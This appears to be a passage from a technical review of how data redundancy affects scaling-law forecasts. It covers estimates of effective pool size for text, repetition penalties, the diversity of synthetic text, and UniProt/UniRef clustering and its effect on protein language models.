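For a sample of 100,000 documents with M = 0.82, m₀ = 0.80 and m₊ = 1, q is 0.10 and K_eff is about 950,000. If the true value of m₀ were 0.81, q would be 0.053 and K_eff about 1.85 million. An error of 0.01 in the background similarity would therefore roughly double the estimated pool and halve the predicted penalty. The estimate also depends on m₊, which is 1 for exact copies but lower for translations and paraphrases. Setting m₊ to 0.95 would reduce the first estimate to about 700,000. The team suggests calibrating m₊ on known translations.

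With the true pool sizes, the law's predictions differed from the measured losses by an average of 0.77% and a median of 0.28%. With the estimated sizes, the average error was 0.90% and the median 0.24%. The averages are well above the medians, so a few runs must have much larger errors than the rest. On the loss curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted to models of the same sizes, a 0.8% error for the largest model is equivalent to about 12% of its compute.

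These errors are a best case for a forecaster. The team had measured L∞(C) at every compute level, but a developer planning a very large run has to extrapolate it from small runs. Small runs contain few repeats, so they are a reasonable basis, but any extrapolation error carries over to the forecast. The team also knew m₊ because the copies were exact.

The law has less theoretical support for the runs with the largest penalties. Its derivation gives a penalty proportional to the reuse ratio only when that ratio is about 1 or less, and for the largest model on the smallest pool it was around 69. The derivation also assumes that the data term is a fairly steady share of the loss, but with the refitted Chinchilla constants that share falls from about 29% for a compute-optimal model of 34 million parameters to 18% for one of 344 million and 4% for Chinchilla. The fractional penalty should therefore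 grow more slowly at large scale than a power law fitted to small models predicts.

### Model size or data per parameter

In the training experiment, the pool stayed the same as the models grew, so the larger models both made more passes over the text and had fewer unique tokens per parameter. For the smallest pool, going from 34 million to 344 million parameters raises (R − 1) × N/U, the quantity in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty, more than a hundredfold.

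Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, separated the effect of model size from the effect of having fewer unique tokens per parameter. With a fixed supply of 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. When every model had 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Across a grid of models trained for up to 16 passes, the number of extra passes times the number of parameters per unique token, (R − 1) × N/U, explained 96% of the variation in the penalty for repetition. Adding a term for model size changed the prediction by only about 4%.

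In another experiment, they kept the training budget at 20 tokens per parameter and took half of it from a subset seen eight times. The damage was a third lower for a 1.2-billion-parameter model than for a 45-million-parameter one on web text, and a fifth lower on computer code. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that damage grew with model size at the same budget, but they compared each model at its most harmful repeat count, which was always above 100.

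So larger models do not seem inherently more sensitive to a few exact repeats, but they perform worse when the supply of unique text does not keep up with their size. This removes some of the support for Kazdan and colleagues' thesis, because exact copies are always fully aligned and can't reveal a rise in ρ. The team could not afford to train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, and called exact copies a pessimistic stand-in. A direct test would be to train models of several sizes on pools of translations or paraphrases, and compare their loss with that of models trained on the same number of unrelated documents.

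Chai and Xiong have not ruled out a semantic effect, since they too repeated exact text. Their models were also small, and they trained without weight decay, which would have made repetition less harmful.

### What larger models can reproduce

Research on memorization gives indirect evidence that more text is redundant for larger models. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that the share of training text a model memorizes rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the model's size. Some of that text may be predictable without being memorized. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) separates passages that a model reproduces because it saw them in training from passages that are likely anyway. Larger models reproduced more of both kinds, but the truly memorized share generally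 fell. In one dataset where every passage occurred only once in training, about 40% of the passages were likely anyway.

Kazdan and colleagues call a passage redundant for a model if the model could have predicted it from similar text, because it then carries little new information. However, the measurement concerns reproduction and does not show how much a second version of a document would lower the loss.

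Training settings can distort comparisons between model sizes. In *TRAP* (2026), a study of private-data memorization, a 1-billion-parameter model appeared to memorize less than a 70-million-parameter one, but the larger model had trained at a tenth of the learning rate. With the same settings, size mostly changed how fast the models memorized.

### The diversity of synthetic text

Developers increasingly add text written by language models to their training data, which raises the token count without necessarily adding much new content. Kazdan and colleagues repeated their nearest-neighbour analysis on 44 million synthetic documents from *Recycling the Web* (2025), which uses a language model to rewrite web pages. With these documents, the gap departed from its power law at about a tenth of the corpus size seen with FineWeb-Edu-Dedup. They concluded that synthetic text is less diverse.

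The comparison may exaggerate the difference. A random subset of a given size is 4.3 times as likely to contain a document's copy when it comes from 44 million documents instead of 190 million. If leftover near-duplicates cause the bend, it would come about four times earlier for the smaller corpus even if both corpora had the same share of copies. Lower diversity would then account for the remaining factor of two or three.

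Other measurements do show that synthetic text is less diverse than human-written text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that as the amount of text increases, vocabulary grows much faster in human-written text than in synthetic text, whichever model wrote it. The difference in diversity therefore widens with scale, and small samples will understate it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found that ordinary rephrasing produces text with lower perplexity and loses the long tail of unusual documents. Training the rephrasing model for the task preserved most of the tail.

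Predictable text may also be worth repeating fewer times. Among the seven sources Chai and Xiong tested, loss rose faster on those with lower entropy once training went beyond the best number of passes. After 16 passes, the loss on computer code was well above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. If rephrased text behaves like code in this respect, a developer should repeat it less often than the original.

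Synthetic text has been useful for training small models despite its low diversity. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The *Recycling the Web* corpus scored 13.49, almost as high as the 13.77 of DCLM, the best natural corpus in the comparison. With the team's own rewriting prompts, mixtures of original and synthetic text beat synthetic text alone, and models did best when 60–80% of the tokens were synthetic. For example, web pages rewritten as tutorials scored 14.30 when mixed equally with original text and 12.32 when used alone.

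This doesn't contradict the warning about scale, since the penalty for a limited pool is small in small models. But sameness did hurt even here. When Niklaus and colleagues asked Qwen 3 to turn web pages into mathematics problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2, a model of similar size, followed the instructions less reliably, and only 68% of a sample of its outputs contained complete solutions. Yet its text varied more and made better training data, with an average score of 16.55 against 14.49 across four rewriting formats. The overall correlation between rigid formatting and lower scores was only −0.29, so other differences between the two models may explain part of the gap.

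Much of the new content in a synthetic corpus comes from the documents used to prompt the generator. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) tested this with school mathematics problems, using 0.1% to 10% of an existing set as seeds and having GPT-4.1 write many new problems from each. The measured diversity of the resulting datasets correlated with the performance of a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on them. A forecaster who counts only generated tokens would miss these differences in diversity, because a developer can produce any number of tokens from the same seeds.

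## How protein databases grow with and without redundancy

Redundancy is easier to measure in protein databases than in text. UniProt has published counts at three similarity thresholds since 2004, so anyone can compare the growth of the raw collection with that of its distinct content. The source of the copies is also clear, because laboratories repeatedly sequence the same species.

### Thousands of genomes from one bacterium

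During an outbreak, laboratories sequence the infecting bacterium from many patients. Each genome they submit adds its proteome, the complete set of proteins it encodes, and nearly all of these match proteins already in the database. By January 2015, UniProt's main database, UniProtKB, had more than 6 million records for *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, which has about 4,000 proteins.

UniProt began removing redundant proteomes that year, as Bursteinas, Britto and colleagues (2016) describe in *Minimizing proteome redundancy in the UniProt Knowledgebase*. Their program measured how much of one proteome had counterparts in another with at least 90% sequence identity, and removed a proteome only if a sufficiently similar one remained. The table shows the effect on three heavily sequenced species.

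| Species | Proteomes before | Proteomes kept | Records removed | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | 1,987 | 65 | 9.6 million | 317,761 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 4,130 | 15 | 11.0 million | 41,068 |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | 1,705 | 8 | 6.8 million | 32,028 |

By this measure, the raw count overstated the content of the tuberculosis records more than 200-fold and that of the *E. coli* records about 30-fold, so no single correction factor would have worked for both.

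The first run of UniProt's redundancy filter removed 47 million sequences, about half of the database, according to the consortium's overview article *UniProt*. UniProt has filtered new proteomes ever since. By 2022, the filter had classed 283,375 proteomes as redundant, more than 60% of the total (UniProt Consortium, 2022).

### How UniRef builds its clusters

UniProt builds the three UniRef databases one after another. UniRef100 merges identical sequences from any organism, along with fragments that exactly match part of a longer sequence. UniRef90 then clusters the UniRef100 entries at 90% identity, and UniRef50 clusters the UniRef90 entries at 50%.

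*UniRef clusters* (Suzek, Wang and colleagues, 2014) describes clustering protein sequences with a program called CD-HIT. The program sorts the sequences by length and makes the longest one the seed of the first cluster. Each later sequence joins a cluster if it is similar enough to that cluster's seed, and otherwise becomes the seed of a new one. The number of clusters therefore depends partly on which sequences are longest. For example, protein B might be similar to both A and C, while A and C are not similar to each other. If B is the longest, all three form one cluster, but if A is the longest, C gets its own.

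Since January 2013, a sequence must also overlap at least 80% of the seed's length to join a UniRef90 or UniRef50 cluster. Without this rule, a polyprotein (a long chain that cells cut into several working proteins) could share a cluster with each of its parts. The rule raised the number of UniRef50 clusters by less than 5%. UniRef100 has no such rule because it would prevent fragments from being absorbed.

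A single sequencing error can add to the count at all three UniRef levels. If a fragment of 60 amino acids exactly matches part of a 400-amino-acid protein, UniRef100 merges it into the full protein's entry. If an error changes one amino acid, UniRef100 lists the fragment separately. The fragment can't join the full protein's cluster in UniRef90 or UniRef50 either, because it covers only 15% of the protein's length. It therefore forms a new cluster at both levels unless it can join a similar fragment's cluster.

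Cluster sizes are very uneven. In 2014, 67% of UniRef50 clusters had a single member, but these roughly 8 million clusters contained only about 8% of the 96 million source sequences. The largest cluster contained 76,446 versions of cytochrome c oxidase subunit 1, part of an enzyme that cells use in respiration.

### Clusters grow more slowly than sequences

In 2004, merging identical sequences shrank the database by only 5%, while clustering at 50% identity shrank it by 70%. By 2014, the reductions were 54% and 88%. An appendix to *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) lists the counts for every year from 2011 to 2025. The table combines some of these counts with counts from Suzek and colleagues for September 2014 and from UniProt (2026) for January 2026.

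| Date | UniRef100 (millions) | UniRef90 (millions) | UniRef50 (millions) | UniRef50 as a share of UniRef100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 11.7 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 31% |
| September 2014 | 44.4 | 25.9 | 11.9 | 27% |
| 2016 | 72.9 | 39.4 | 16.0 | 22% |
| 2021 | 262.1 | 130.7 | 49.1 | 19% |
| 2025 | 454.0 | 204.8 | 69.3 | 15% |
| January 2026 | 475.2 | 188.8 | 60.3 | 13% |

From September 2014 to January 2026, UniRef100 grew by a factor of 10.7, UniRef90 by 7.3 and UniRef50 by 5.1. If UniRef50 grows as a power of UniRef100, the exponent over this period is log 5.1 / log 10.7, or 0.69. With that exponent, each doubling of UniRef100 would make UniRef50 about 1.6 times as large.

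However, UniProt began a large clean-up in late 2025, which affects the January 2026 counts. Ending the same calculation with the 2025 counts raises the exponent to 0.76. The exponent also varies across the yearly counts.

| Period | Exponent for UniRef90 | Exponent for UniRef50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2016 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2016–2021 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2021–2025 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 2011–2025 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

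Forecasts would suffer little if the useful amount of data grew as a constant power of D. If it grew as D^0.8, for example, the data term would still be a power of D, with exponent 0.8β instead of β, and a fit to models trained on successive releases would estimate 0.8β directly. Forecasts go wrong when the growth exponent changes. Extending the 2016–2021 trend would have given about 79 million UniRef50 clusters at the size that UniRef100 reached in 2025, 15% more than there were. Exponents over shorter periods are too noisy to use. UniRef50 grew by 50% between the 2017 and 2018 counts and by only 8% in the following year, while UniRef100 grew by 41% and 29% over the same two periods.

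The recent slowdown probably reflects where the new sequences came from. UniRef combines UniProtKB with selected records from UniParc, UniProt's archive of every distinct sequence it has received, including those removed from UniProtKB or never included in it. Between 2021 and 2025, UniProtKB grew by 45 million entries and UniRef100 by 192 million. Even if every UniProtKB entry had its own UniRef100 cluster, at least 200 million clusters had no member in UniProtKB in 2025, compared with at least 54 million in 2021. Many of these sequences probably come from extra strains of well-studied species, which UniProt filters out of UniProtKB but keeps in the archive.

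### A natural experiment in removing redundancy

In 2024, UniProtKB had about 246 million entries. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) announced in *UniProt* that the database would keep mainly reference proteomes, one or a few representative proteomes for each species. *A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt* (Raposo, Martinez Marin and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection. For each species, a program clusters the proteins of all candidate proteomes at 90% identity. It then looks for the fewest proteomes that represent most of the clusters, with a preference for complete proteomes and existing references.

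UniProt expected the change to cover 34% more species with 43% fewer proteins, according to its announcement, *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025). By January 2026, UniProtKB had 203 million entries, 17% fewer than in 2024.

Turnover in UniProtKB was much larger than the net fall. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) reports that, as of 20 January 2026, 125.9 million entries had last appeared in the database during 2025. Since the database had shrunk by only about 50 million entries from its 2025 count, it must have gained more than 70 million new ones. Of the 200 million entries present that day, UniProt had marked 58.8 million for removal and planned to keep 141.1 million.

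UniProt scheduled that removal for release 2026_02, and Raposo and colleagues report that the new method has cut the number of proteins by 43%. The removal does not affect Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed section. In the most recent release, 2026_04 of 4 November 2026, Swiss-Prot had 576,073 entries, 332 of them new, according to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026).

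The number of UniRef50 clusters fell by 13% between the 2025 count and January 2026, while UniRef100 grew by 5%. UniRef90 fell by 9% from the 208 million clusters that UniProt (2025) had reported in June. The drop in UniRef50 suggests that the clean-up removed more than near-copies, because removing near-copies alone should hardly have changed the number of UniRef50 clusters.

One possible reason is that UniProt removed unusual proteins along with the copies. It first removed proteins from organisms without a formal classification, many of which have no close relatives in the database. Its selection method also generally excludes proteomes assembled from environmental DNA. According to Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, UniProt planned to keep only 22.6% of archaeal entries, with those already removed included in the total, and 62.5% of those from eukaryotes such as animals and plants. Some little-studied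 archaeal lineages lost nearly all their proteins.

Changes in clustering could also explain the drop in UniRef50. Suzek and colleagues report that UniProt recomputed all clusters from scratch at the end of each year and otherwise added new sequences to existing clusters where it could. A January count can therefore differ from the previous one even if the underlying sequences are the same. The published totals don't separate these effects, so the drop shouldn't be read as a loss of diversity.

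Selecting whole proteomes also discards different information than clustering individual sequences does. An *E. coli* strain has about 4,300 genes, but the species as a whole has more than 13,000, because strains carry different optional genes. A single reference strain would omit thousands of these genes. Clustering at 90% identity would merge the shared proteins and keep the optional ones. UniProt partly avoids this loss by keeping nine reference proteomes for *E. coli*.

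The number of entries in UniProtKB is a poor measure of the supply of protein data. It halved in 2015 and fell sharply again in 2025–2026, but the removed sequences remained in UniParc, which held 1.05 billion sequences in January 2026.

### New clusters from environmental DNA

Many microbes don't grow in laboratories, so biologists also sequence DNA directly from soil, seawater or the gut and predict proteins from the pieces. These metagenomic collections are much larger than UniRef. In *The Dayhoff Atlas*, Yang, Alamdari and colleagues describe GigaRef, which combines UniRef with eight metagenomic databases and contains 3.34 billion sequences. The Big Fantastic Database, which the protein-structure program AlphaFold2 searches, was built from more than 2.4 billion sequences.

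From UniRef to GigaRef, the number of clusters grew faster than the number of sequences, the reverse of the pattern within UniRef. GigaRef has about 16 times as many sequences as UniRef90 and about 24 times as many clusters as UniRef50, roughly 1.7 billion in all. UniRef's exponents describe growth when laboratories keep sequencing mostly the same kinds of organisms, so a forecast based on them would not have predicted a new source of this size.

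GigaRef has only about two sequences per cluster, while UniRef in 2025 had between six and seven UniRef100 entries per UniRef50 cluster. Many GigaRef clusters therefore probably contain a single sequence. That sequence could be a rare protein, a fragment or a prediction error, and each adds one to the cluster count.

Some of the growth comes from how the databases predict proteins. MGnify, a large metagenomic database, combines the results of two gene-prediction programs and includes DNA that hasn't been assigned to a genome, according to *Microbiome Datahub*. The *Microbiome Datahub* collection has 450 million proteins, all from assembled genomes. Assembled DNA often breaks off in the middle of a gene, and the 80% overlap rule would keep many of the resulting fragments out of the full protein's cluster.

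Few metagenomic proteins with high-confidence predicted structures are entirely new. *Functional profiling of the sequence stockpile* compared 53.5 million such proteins with UniRef100 and found that only 54,359, about 0.1%, had less than 30% identity to every sequence there. This probably understates the novelty of metagenomic data, because structure predictors are most confident about proteins that resemble known ones. The 30% threshold also excludes some proteins that could start a new UniRef50 cluster, such as one with 40% identity to its closest relative.

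Other evidence suggests much of the new material is real. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder cite a survey of 26,931 environmental samples that found 1.17 billion protein sequences with no detectable similarity to those from 102,491 reference genomes or to a standard catalogue of protein families. These formed 106,198 clusters of more than 100 members each. Random errors would rarely produce the same sequence a hundred times. A prediction program can repeat a systematic error, such as translating DNA that encodes no protein, wherever that DNA occurs, but this is unlikely to explain most of the clusters.

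Repetition is useful evidence that a metagenomic protein exists, much as heavy copying can be a sign of quality in filtered web text. A forecaster could count only clusters with members from at least two independent samples, which would give a conservative estimate because it leaves out real proteins seen only once. Including the singletons gives an upper estimate. They are unlikely to be pure noise, since a small model trained on GigaRef was somewhat more likely than one trained on UniRef90 to generate proteins that bacteria could produce.

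### Choosing an identity threshold

In January 2026, UniProt's databases held 1.05 billion sequences in UniParc, 475 million in UniRef100, 203 million in UniProtKB, 189 million in UniRef90 and 60 million in UniRef50. A forecaster who counts UniRef100 entries as new data finds about eight times as much as one who counts UniRef50 clusters. At 363 amino acids per protein, the Swiss-Prot average, UniRef100 would contain about 172 billion tokens and UniRef50 about 22 billion. Both estimates are probably too high, since these databases contain more fragments than Swiss-Prot.

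A 90% threshold has a reasonable biological basis. Raposo and colleagues chose it after measuring the average similarity between equivalent proteins in different proteomes of the same species. It therefore merges most of the proteins added by repeated sequencing of a species, while usually keeping proteins from distantly related species separate.

The argument for clustering proteins at 50% sequence identity is that members of the same cluster usually share functions. Suzek and colleagues tested this using the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what proteins do. Members shared at least some functions in 97% of UniRef50 clusters and 99% of UniRef90 clusters, and all members had identical descriptions in 66% and 76%, respectively. Much of this agreement could be circular, because databases often assign a protein's function based on its similarity to other proteins. But among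 clusters with members from 12 well-studied organisms, the shares with common functions were still 95% and 97%.

Shared function does not make two proteins redundant for a language model, because the differences between relatives show which changes a protein tolerates. The similarity threshold that suits a model of protein families is therefore likely to be too low for predicting the effects of mutations. Differences between strains can matter too. UniProt marked for removal more than 99% of its over 63,000 records for the HIV protein Gag. Removing them makes searches easier but hides much of the variation that researchers use to study how the virus evolves.

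Any fixed threshold also counts a relative as either a copy or wholly new, whereas effective sample size can count it as partly new. If members of the same UniRef50 cluster had a gradient alignment of 0.5, each cluster would be equivalent to at most two independent sequences. The 475 million UniRef100 entries would then be equivalent to between 60 and 121 million independent sequences, provided that proteins in different clusters were unrelated and training gave less weight to large clusters. An alignment of 0.1 would raise the upper limit to 475 million, the full count. The threshold therefore matters less than how much a model still learns from a protein's relatives, which depends on the model as well as the database.

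## What protein language models gain from more sequences

How much a language model learns from one more protein depends on what it can already predict from that protein's relatives. Researchers have measured this by training models on databases with different sizes and similarity thresholds. More sequences usually lower the loss, but they often do little to improve predictions of how mutations affect a protein, and sometimes make them worse.

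### Learning objectives and tests

Protein language models learn by predicting amino acids. A next-token model reads a sequence from one end and predicts each amino acid from the ones before it, as most text models do. A masked model is given a sequence with some positions hidden, typically 15%, and predicts them from the context on both sides. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. A model that predicts well therefore has to pick up some of the constraints that structure and function place on a sequence, even though neither kind of model is given any information about what a protein does.

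Loss and perplexity mean the same thing for proteins as for text. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a model that gives each one equal probability has a perplexity of 20. Most of the models below have perplexities between 9 and 12 on held-out sequences.

Biologists often care more about whether a model can tell a harmful mutation from a harmless one. ProteinGym, a standard benchmark, collects over 200 laboratory experiments. Each measured how many different mutations in one protein affect a property such as the growth of cells carrying that protein. The model scores a mutation by comparing the probabilities of the mutated and natural sequences. If it gives the natural amino acid a probability of 0.30 and the substitute 0.03, the score is ln(0.03/0.30), or −2.3. The benchmark result is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking of the mutants and the laboratory's, which is 1 for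 identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

### Repeating UniRef and adding metagenomic data

*Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large scaling study of both next-token and masked protein models, covering over 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. The first runs each used 200 billion tokens from a copy of UniRef50 that had only 15.2 billion, so the models saw every sequence about 13 times. Going from 150 million to 3 billion parameters brought diminishing returns for next-token models and severe overfitting for masked ones.

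The team tried three ways of ordering the repeats, including sampling with replacement and reshuffling after each pass, and the 3-billion-parameter masked model overfitted with all three. The team attributes this to the two-sided context, which helps a masked model memorize sequences faster. They also trained without dropout, a common method for reducing overfitting.

To get more unseen text, they added metagenomic proteins. The combined dataset had 939 million sequences.

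| Part of the dataset | Sequences (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| UniRef50 cluster representatives | 54 | 15.2 |
| Further UniRef90 sequences | 102 | 37.8 |
| Metagenomic cluster representatives | 208 | 37.7 |
| Other members of the metagenomic clusters | 575 | 103 |

With this dataset, the overfitting disappeared and the models did much better on 3,000 test proteins with no detectable similarity to the training data. The comparison is between 13 passes over one dataset and a single pass over another, so it shows that unseen sequences help in general, but not that they have to be especially diverse. Cheng and colleagues describe all 194 billion tokens as unique, but counting each cluster once would leave only about 53 billion.

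The lack of overfitting is consistent with the penalty that Lovelace and colleagues found for text, which grows with the number of extra passes times the number of parameters per unique token. That product is about 2.4 for the 3-billion-parameter model on UniRef50 and only 0.06 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues later trained for about five passes over the larger dataset. This model's perplexity on dissimilar proteins was 10.33, almost the same as the 10.21 of a 10.7-billion-parameter model trained with equal compute for 1.4 passes.

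To check data quality, the team trained two models of 85 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each, one on UniRef90 and one on the metagenomic sequences. The metagenomic model had a higher validation loss, but the two did about equally well at predicting which amino acids touch and which fold a protein has. A forecast based on loss would have ranked the metagenomic data below UniRef90 despite the similar performance on these tasks.

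The team fitted the scaling laws to runs that had not repeated any data. In these fits, the best model size grows as C^0.58 for next-token models and C^0.78 for masked ones, where C is training compute, and the best number of tokens grows as C^0.42 and C^0.23, respectively. With 100 times the compute, a text model on the Chinchilla rule needs ten times as many tokens, a next-token protein model about 7 times and a masked one about 3 times. If the fits hold, masked protein models will run short of data much later than they would under the Chinchilla rule. The low token exponents may partly reflect redundancy, because extra tokens are worth less when most of them come from known clusters. Redundancy can't explain the gap between the two objectives, because both used the same data.

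As a test, Cheng and colleagues trained a masked model with 10.7 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. This took the same compute as training the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, Meta's family of masked models. That version had used about a trillion tokens, most of them repeats. The new model matched or slightly outperformed ESM-2 on seven of eight tasks.

Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) were much more pessimistic, concluding in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* that neither more parameters nor more data would help. They trained masked models of 5 to 650 million parameters for one pass over subsets of UniRef50, and every model ended at a loss of about 2.4, a perplexity of 11. However, their datasets ranged only from 6.5 to 20.8 billion tokens. One of their fits gives an optimal size of about 50 billion parameters for 10^17 operations, which is only enough to train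 a model that large on about a thousand proteins. A 3-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, described below, also contradicts a general plateau, with a loss of 2.19 on held-out UniRef50 sequences.

### Fourteen yearly snapshots

Another way to measure the value of new sequences is to hold the model fixed while the database grows. Spinner and colleagues did this with 14 AMPLIFY models, all with 120 million parameters. Each was trained on a different year's release of UniRef100, from 2011 to 2024. They tested the models on 213 ProteinGym datasets.

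The best year's model had an average correlation of 0.38. Scores went up and down from year to year but dropped consistently between 2018 and 2021. The paper reports that UniRef100 gained a billion sequences over that period, but its own appendix lists only 262 million in total for 2021, so the gain must have been under 190 million.

The average combines very different results for different protein families. Spinner and colleagues sorted the proteins by their effective number of related sequences divided by protein length. Predictions for proteins with many relatives tended to improve with later releases, while those for proteins with few improved little or got worse. For β-lactamase, a heavily studied *E. coli* enzyme that breaks down penicillin, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6.

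The team also tested whether later models gave better input to a supervised predictor. They trained a simple regression on the models' internal representations and some of the laboratory measurements. The correlation was 0.52 with a random 10% of the measurements and about 0.675 with 80%, whichever year's model they used.

Random splits overstate the accuracy of such predictors, because different mutations at the same position can be in both the training and test sets. A regression whose only input was which amino acid had changed beat the language models on random splits until there was a lot of labelled data. When the team kept whole positions or stretches of the protein out of training, that regression's correlation fell to near zero. On these stricter splits, the language-model regressions still improved with more measurements, but showed no consistent trend with the year of the database.

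Spinner and colleagues conclude that the task is not saturated, partly because scores still change with the sequences each release adds or removes. This is weak evidence, because a saturated model's scores could also vary with the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data, and AMPLIFY had only one seed per year. The β-lactamase result is better evidence that new sequences can still help, but it comes from one well-covered family.

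The fixed model size also limits the conclusion. According to Cheng and colleagues' fit, a masked model with 120 million parameters uses compute most efficiently when trained on about 70 billion tokens. The 2021 release of UniRef100 had about 95 billion, assuming the average sequence length in Swiss-Prot. The fit describes how to divide compute between model size and training tokens, not how much a model can learn, but larger models might have gained more from the later releases.

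Redundancy probably accounts for only part of the drop. Most sequences added in the year after the 2018 count had close relatives in the database, but from 2016 to 2021, UniRef50 grew almost as fast as UniRef100.

### Lower loss with worse mutation predictions

ProteinGym is also a poor guide to saturation because its scores can fall while the loss improves. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 154 ProteinGym experiments. The ESM-2 models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters scored higher than the one with 15 billion. In the xTrimoPGLM family, the 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than those with 10 and 100 billion.

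This happens because of how the models score mutations. A model that has learned nothing gives all 20 amino acids the same probability, so every mutation scores zero. An overconfident model might give the natural amino acid a probability of 0.98 and split the remaining 0.02 among the other 19, so every mutation at that position scores around −7. Neither model can separate harmful mutations from harmless ones. Hou and colleagues found that predictions were best when the loss on the natural sequence was about 1.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.3 for the correct amino acid. Larger models have a loss below that level on more proteins.

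For PTEN, a human protein that suppresses tumours, the predictions of the ESM-2 model with 150 million parameters reached a correlation of 0.55 with measurements of cell growth, while those of the models with 8 million and 15 billion parameters both stayed below 0.3. The largest model predicted that most of the mutations were harmful, but only about 20% were harmful in the laboratory.

Adding training data, like adding parameters, can raise the probability a model assigns to a protein, because proteins with more relatives in UniRef50 tend to get higher probabilities. A growing database could therefore push proteins with many relatives past the probability range where the model performs best. But Hou and colleagues report that having too many relatives in the training set did not cause the fall in performance at high probabilities, and they found no simple rule for which proteins gained probability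 as models grew. So a drop in performance after adding data does not show that the added data was redundant.

Hou and colleagues also measured the effect of random seeds by comparing five copies of ESM-1v, an earlier masked model, that differed only in seed. For about 10% of the ProteinGym proteins, the loss varied by more than 0.5 across the copies. One protein had a loss of 1.1 in one copy and 2.3 in another. Averaging over 213 datasets would cancel much of this noise in Spinner and colleagues' results, but how much remains is unknown.

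### Training on UniRef50, UniRef90 or UniRef100

According to *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025), developers use UniRef50 for its low redundancy and UniRef100 for its coverage, and often choose UniRef90 for predicting mutation effects. Direct comparisons have given conflicting results about which is best.

Cheng and colleagues cite two comparisons of training datasets from the ESM project. In one, a masked model of about 670 million parameters had lower perplexity after training on datasets based on UniRef50 than on UniRef100. In the other, UniRef90 worked best. By contrast, *Tranception* (2022), which describes a next-token model for mutation prediction, found that UniRef100 gave the lowest loss and the best predictions, and the larger models in that paper were trained on it.

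The lower loss on UniRef100 in *Tranception* means little, because each model's loss was measured on its own training data and near-copies make UniRef100 easier to predict. The better mutation predictions do favour UniRef100, but each run drew about 154 million sequences. At the databases' 2021 sizes, that is around three passes over UniRef50 and little more than half a pass over UniRef100, so the comparison mixes the effect of close relatives with that of exact repeats.

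A more recent comparison found almost no difference. The model card for Microsoft's *Dayhoff-170M-UR90-HL-8000* lists results for a family of next-token models, including models of the same size trained on different databases. One of these databases, GigaRef, adds metagenomic sequences to UniRef.

| Parameters | Training data | Perplexity on UniRef50 | Perplexity on GigaRef | ProteinGym correlation |
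|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | UniRef50 | 11.62 | 11.88 | 0.353 |
| 170 million | UniRef90 | 11.52 | 11.85 | 0.354 |
| 170 million | GigaRef | 13.67 | 9.36 | 0.199 |
| 3 billion | UniRef90 | 8.95 | 9.64 | 0.394 |
| 3 billion | GigaRef and sets of related proteins | 11.95 | 6.68 | 0.328 |

UniRef90 has about three times as many sequences as UniRef50, yet switching to it changed the ProteinGym score by only 0.001. If a relative with 50–90% sequence identity were as useful for training as a new protein, the larger database should have helped more, provided the runs were long enough to use the extra sequences. But the model, at 170 million parameters, may have been too small to benefit.

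Developers can also keep every sequence and change how often the model trains on each one. In *Generating functional and multistate proteins with a multimodal diffusion transformer*, the team drew each training example by picking a random cluster of proteins with similar structures, then a cluster of similar sequences within it, and finally one protein. They found that clustering by structure, instead of by sequence alone, made the generated proteins more diverse. But the dataset had 128 million sequences in 1.24 million structural clusters, so in 128 million draws a protein alone in its cluster would come up about 100 times. Cluster-weighted sampling therefore replaces many near-copies of common proteins with exact repeats of rare ones, which a large model can memorize.

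### Scaling diversity instead of count

In the Microsoft results for GigaRef, the benefit of diversity depends heavily on the test. The 170-million-parameter model trained on GigaRef predicted other GigaRef sequences far better than its UniRef counterparts, but its ProteinGym correlation was little more than half of theirs. A variant of the 3-billion-parameter GigaRef model, which predicts UniRef50 better and GigaRef worse than the version in the table, scored 0.417 on ProteinGym, the highest in the family. ProteinGym consists of proteins that biologists chose to study, so the sequences that help most on it may be those closest to UniRef's.

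The models ranked differently when tested on generating new proteins. Yang and colleagues tested whether *E. coli* could produce proteins designed by the models. It produced 27.6% of those from the small UniRef90 model and 34.5% of those from the small GigaRef model. A model with 3 billion parameters and more training data reached only 35.7%. A small model trained on UniRef50 plus synthetic sequences designed to fit 240,811 computer-generated protein backbones reached 51.7%. On ProteinGym, that model scored 0.341, slightly below the one trained on UniRef50 alone. A forecaster would draw opposite conclusions about the synthetic data from these two tests.

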